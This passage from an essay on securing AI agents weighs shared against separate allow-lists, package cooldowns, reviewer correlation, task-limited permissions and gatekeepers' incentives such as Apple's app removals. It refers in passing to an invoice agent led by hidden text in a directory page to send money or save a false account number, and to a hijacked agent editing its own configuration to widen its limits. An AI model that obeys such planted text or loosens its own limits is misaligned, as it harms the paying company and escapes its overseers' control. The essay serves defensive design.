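Separate lists may also be less independent than they look, because many administrators start from the same vendor's list of common work sites. Suppose that in 2% of years, attackers take over a site that 60% of the organizations have approved. If each organization also has a 1.8% chance of some unrelated compromise, the expected number of compromised organizations is still about 30 a year. But when attackers take over the common site, about 600 organizations are compromised together, and this happens four times as often as a failure of the shared list.

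| Assumptions | Expected compromises a year: shared list | Expected compromises a year: separate lists | Chance that at least 500 fail in one year: shared list | Chance that at least 500 fail in one year: separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 | 30 | 0.5% | Negligible |
| Worse shared list (4% a year) | 40 | 30 | 4% | Negligible |
| Separate lists with a popular site in common | 5 | 30 | 0.5% | 2% |

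A general formula describes this clustering. Let *n* be the number of organizations, *p* the yearly chance that each is compromised and *ρ* the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The yearly number of compromises then has

variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*].

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how much the number varies from year to year. It is about 71 for the shared list and 5 for fully independent lists. At a correlation of about 0.17, the number varies as much with separate lists as with the shared one, and at higher correlations separate lists are worse on both counts. The correlation is about 0.24 in the example with the popular site.

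The ranking also depends on whether each organization suffers more when many are hit in the same year. Suppose total harm grows with the square of the number of organizations hit in a year, because banks and investigators can't help everyone at once. On the starting figures, average harm is then 5,000 units a year with the shared list and about 930 with separate lists, so separate lists are now better. If the separate lists share the popular site, their average rises to about 7,700 and they are worse again.

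Slow revocation can cancel the shared list's advantage. If each compromise costs €4,200 a day and lasts 11 days, as in the invoice example, the separate lists cost the 1,000 organizations about €1.39 million a year. The shared list costs less on average if its operator notices and corrects a compromise within 66 days. DigiNotar's false Google certificate was discovered within that time, but eMudhra's weak keys went unnoticed for 535 days.

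Limiting the damage from each compromise can also change which arrangement costs less. As in the earlier example, one-day permissions could cut the cost of each compromise from €46,200 to €4,200. Separate lists with that limit would cost €126,000 a year, compared with €231,000 for a shared list without it. If the shared list had the same limit, its average cost would fall to €21,000 a year, and its worst year would cost €4.2 million instead of €46.2 million.

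Real values for these probabilities are missing. The Frontier Model Forum says that many agent security issues still lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing. The correlation may be the easiest number to estimate, because a vendor wouldn't have to wait for incidents. It could count how many of its customers' lists contain each site and publish the counts for the most common sites without naming the customers.

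### Central prohibitions with local narrowing

A company can combine a fast central block with short local lists. GitHub's settings for MCP servers work in layers, and a server must pass every layer before an agent can run it. If an error makes a setting unreadable, the software blocks the server. *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, a guide for Microsoft's VS Code editor, adds that a central prohibition applies even to a server that matches the allow-list.

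Local choice makes revocation slow, but the prohibition lets the administrator block a compromised source without first finding every list that contains it. Local narrowing reduces the number of agents that a compromised source reaches. If the central list has 200 entries and the accounts team keeps only the 20 it needs, a takeover of a randomly chosen entry has a one in ten chance of reaching the team's invoice agent. Narrowing helps less with popular sites, since most teams will keep them.

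A prohibition also has to be set in the management system that takes effect. If a company sets the same control in two systems, VS Code doesn't merge the values, so an administrator could add a server to a blocklist that has no effect.

Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a college guide based on advice from NVIDIA's security testers, recommends a similar structure for coding agents. The organization sets blocks that nobody can override. The agent works freely inside its project folder, but outside it can perform only the operations on a narrow list. The agent must not be able to edit its own configuration files, even with the user's approval, because a hijacked agent could then widen its own limits. None of these guides includes data on how many compromises the layers have prevented.

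### Exact versions and waiting periods

Neither layer protects against an update that makes an approved connector malicious. Programmers have dealt with the same problem in packages, the ready-made components that most software uses. Datadog Security Labs shows how a single character in a project's settings determines whether the project accepts only version 3.2.2 of a package or any compatible later version, including versions that have not been written yet.

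A project that accepts updates can at least wait before installing them. In September 2025, an attacker tricked one person into revealing their login details and published malicious versions of more than a dozen packages, which together had over 2 billion downloads a week. The code redirected cryptocurrency payments. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the malicious versions were available for about two hours. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

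Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that added or extended such a delay between September 2025 and February 2026. In *Package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which exposed users for less than a week. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of the widely used package axios. The registry removed them within hours, and Datadog Security Labs concludes that even a one-day wait would have stopped them from spreading.

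*On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) objects that these counts come from a world in which most people did not wait. If everyone waits, attackers may go unnoticed for longer. Suppose that people discover an attack only after a certain number of installations, which takes two hours to reach when nobody waits. If only 1% of users install new versions at once, reaching that number takes 200 hours, or more than eight days, and a three-day delay no longer helps. On these assumptions, at least 2.8% of users would have to install at once for the delay to help. Scanners and security researchers can examine a release without relying on users to install it, which is why GitHub counts on them. It would help to know what share of past attacks they found before any user reported a problem.

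Few projects had adopted a delay before Dependabot made it the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found that 135 had adopted one between July 2025 and April 2026. Most chose seven days. The study didn't measure whether the delay prevented any attacks. One project's settings file contained "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4", which left the project with no delay to protect it. Unlike GitHub's blocking of unreadable MCP settings, this mistake didn't stop anything that the project's owners would notice.

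GitHub acknowledges that a delay does little against a backdoor that stays dormant, and a few days' wait wouldn't have stopped the SolarWinds attack. A delay also fails if attackers change an old version. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* contrasts the axios attack with one on the security scanner Trivy in the same month, in which the attackers overwrote existing versions. Those versions would have looked old enough to install, but their hashes would have changed, so approving exact content would catch a change that a delay would miss.

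Waiting could also save reviewers some work on agent connectors, because so many MCP servers change on their first day that a reviewer who waits three days may have to read a new server only once. A delay won't work for the directory's page, because the agent needs today's information. The company could still hold the first payment to any new account for three days to give the real supplier time to object.

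### Independent reviewers

A second reviewer can catch mistakes that the first one misses, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of bad sources and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, then

share that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 5% of bad sources and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.25% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 2.6%, so the second reviewer only roughly halves the number that get through. Reviewers who use the same scanner or model may be closer to the second case.

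The same applies to facts. The invoice agent could compare the directory's account number with one from another directory, but if both copy from the same database, their agreement means little. The supplier's earlier invoices are a better check because the intruders didn't write them. For tools, registries could measure how often reviewers miss the same attacks by giving several reviewers the same harmless imitation attacks and publishing which ones each missed.

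### Task-limited permissions beneath any list

Limits on what the agent can do protect the company when every earlier check has passed a bad source. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule that an agent should never have all three parts of what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta" at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. The manufacturer could look up suppliers in a session without access to the mailbox or the bank balance, and pass only the address and phone number to the agent that handles invoices. The agent that reads the hidden text in the directory would then have no balance to send.

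Dartmouth recommends short-lived credentials, an environment that the company destroys after each task, and fresh approval for every sensitive action. Destroying the environment can also erase a false account number that the agent saved. Fresh approval works only if sensitive actions are rare enough that people keep reading the approval requests.

The Frontier Model Forum still lists permissions that adapt to each task as an open research question. It notes that withdrawing permissions after every task makes agents less useful for recurring work, such as updating a calendar each day from the inbox. This also applies to the invoice agent, which repeats its work every morning.

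If layers fail independently, their effects multiply. Suppose that narrowing the list of trusted sources lets one takeover in ten reach the invoice agent, and that limited permissions let one in ten of those cause serious harm. Then one takeover in a hundred causes serious harm. The real figure will be higher if the same administrator wrote both the list and the payment policy and trusted the directory for both.

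### The list-keeper's incentives

In all these combinations, a person or company with its own interests still controls a list. App stores are a useful precedent because they have long controlled what people can install, and Apple publishes figures.

A list-keeper has little reason to approve small sources. If the business directory causes a loss, the reviewer who approved it has to explain why, but hardly anyone complains when a label printer with 30 customers never gets a review. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* shows how far a list-keeper's rules can extend beyond security. Apple rejected 2.1 million of the 9.1 million submissions it reviewed, and it cited its performance rules about nine times as often as its safety rules. The report doesn't show whether small developers fare worse.

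A list-keeper may also favour its own services. Meta owns WhatsApp and offers an AI assistant, Meta AI. The European Commission (2026) opened an investigation in December 2025 into a policy that blocked other AI providers from WhatsApp. In March 2026, Meta let them return for a fee, which the Commission considered at first sight equivalent to the ban, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. In June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continues.

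Google has a similar conflict of interest with Android, since its assistant, Gemini, competes with other assistants on Android phones. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced binding measures to give rivals equal access to Android's features. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that five of the twelve features it counts require rivals to get certification, which Google runs. There may be good security reasons to check an assistant before it gets deep access to a phone, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Google refused a rival for those reasons or to protect Gemini.

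Governments can use a central list too, because they have to persuade or threaten only one company. Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026) reports that Russia's total was 171 in 2024 and seven in 2022. Apple does not name the apps, but the investigative outlet iStories thinks they were mainly VPN services, which people use to get around internet blocks. Apple removes such apps only in the country that demands their removal.

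In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after Attorney General Pam Bondi said her office had demanded it. Axios' *ICEBlock creator sues Trump officials over Apple ban* (2025) reports that the developer has accused officials of unconstitutional coercion. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Apple says it acted out of concerns for agents' safety, some of them raised by the administration, after a fatal shooting at an immigration office in Dallas.

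Apple also removed Eyes Up, an archive of videos of immigration raids. Its developer says the app gives no real-time locations. FIRE's *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al*, an account by the developer's lawyers, states that Apple had reviewed and approved the app a month before removing it, and that Apple justified the removal by citing its rule against "mean-spirited" content.

These removals don't appear in Apple's count of government demands. The report lists 39 apps for the United States in 2025, and according to a footnote, all 39 belonged to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and Apple removed them to comply with a law. Published totals can therefore leave out informal pressure entirely. Such removals might be even harder to notice with agents. Someone who searches for a missing app won't find it, but an agent that can no longer read a site will usually answer from the sites that remain.

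### Published criteria and appeals

Defenders of central lists reply that published rules and a right of appeal can keep the list-keeper's decisions fair. Apple has both, and they help some developers. In 2025 it approved 387,087 submissions it had first rejected, so a rejection often means the developer needs to fix something.

Appeals against removal rarely succeed. In 2025 Apple received 26,305 appeals and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says most of the appeals concern apps it removed for fraud or illegality. EU law also requires Apple to run a separate complaints procedure. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints under that procedure in the year to July 2025. Apple took about four days over each and upheld its decision in 43 cases. These figures could mean that Apple removes the right apps or that it seldom admits a mistake.

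An outside panel could help distinguish the two. It would re-decide a random sample of 400 rejected appeals without knowing why Apple had rejected them. If the panel would have restored 5% of the apps, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. A registry for agent tools could include this kind of check from the start and publish every government request it receives, including those made without a legal order.

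Courts offer another remedy, though a slow one. The developer of Eyes Up sued in February 2026, after Apple denied his appeal. In April, a judge found that the government's threats had probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. But the judge could not make Apple restore the app, as Goldman (2026) points out in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*. In November, the government agreed to a permanent order barring such pressure (Focal News, *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app*, 2026).

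Eyes Up stayed available on its own website throughout, and Google's app store still offers it. A company can give its agents a similar alternative by choosing a product that lets it add entries to the vendor's directory. It then has to review those entries itself, and an attacker who can't get into the vendor's directory may try to get past the company's reviewer instead.
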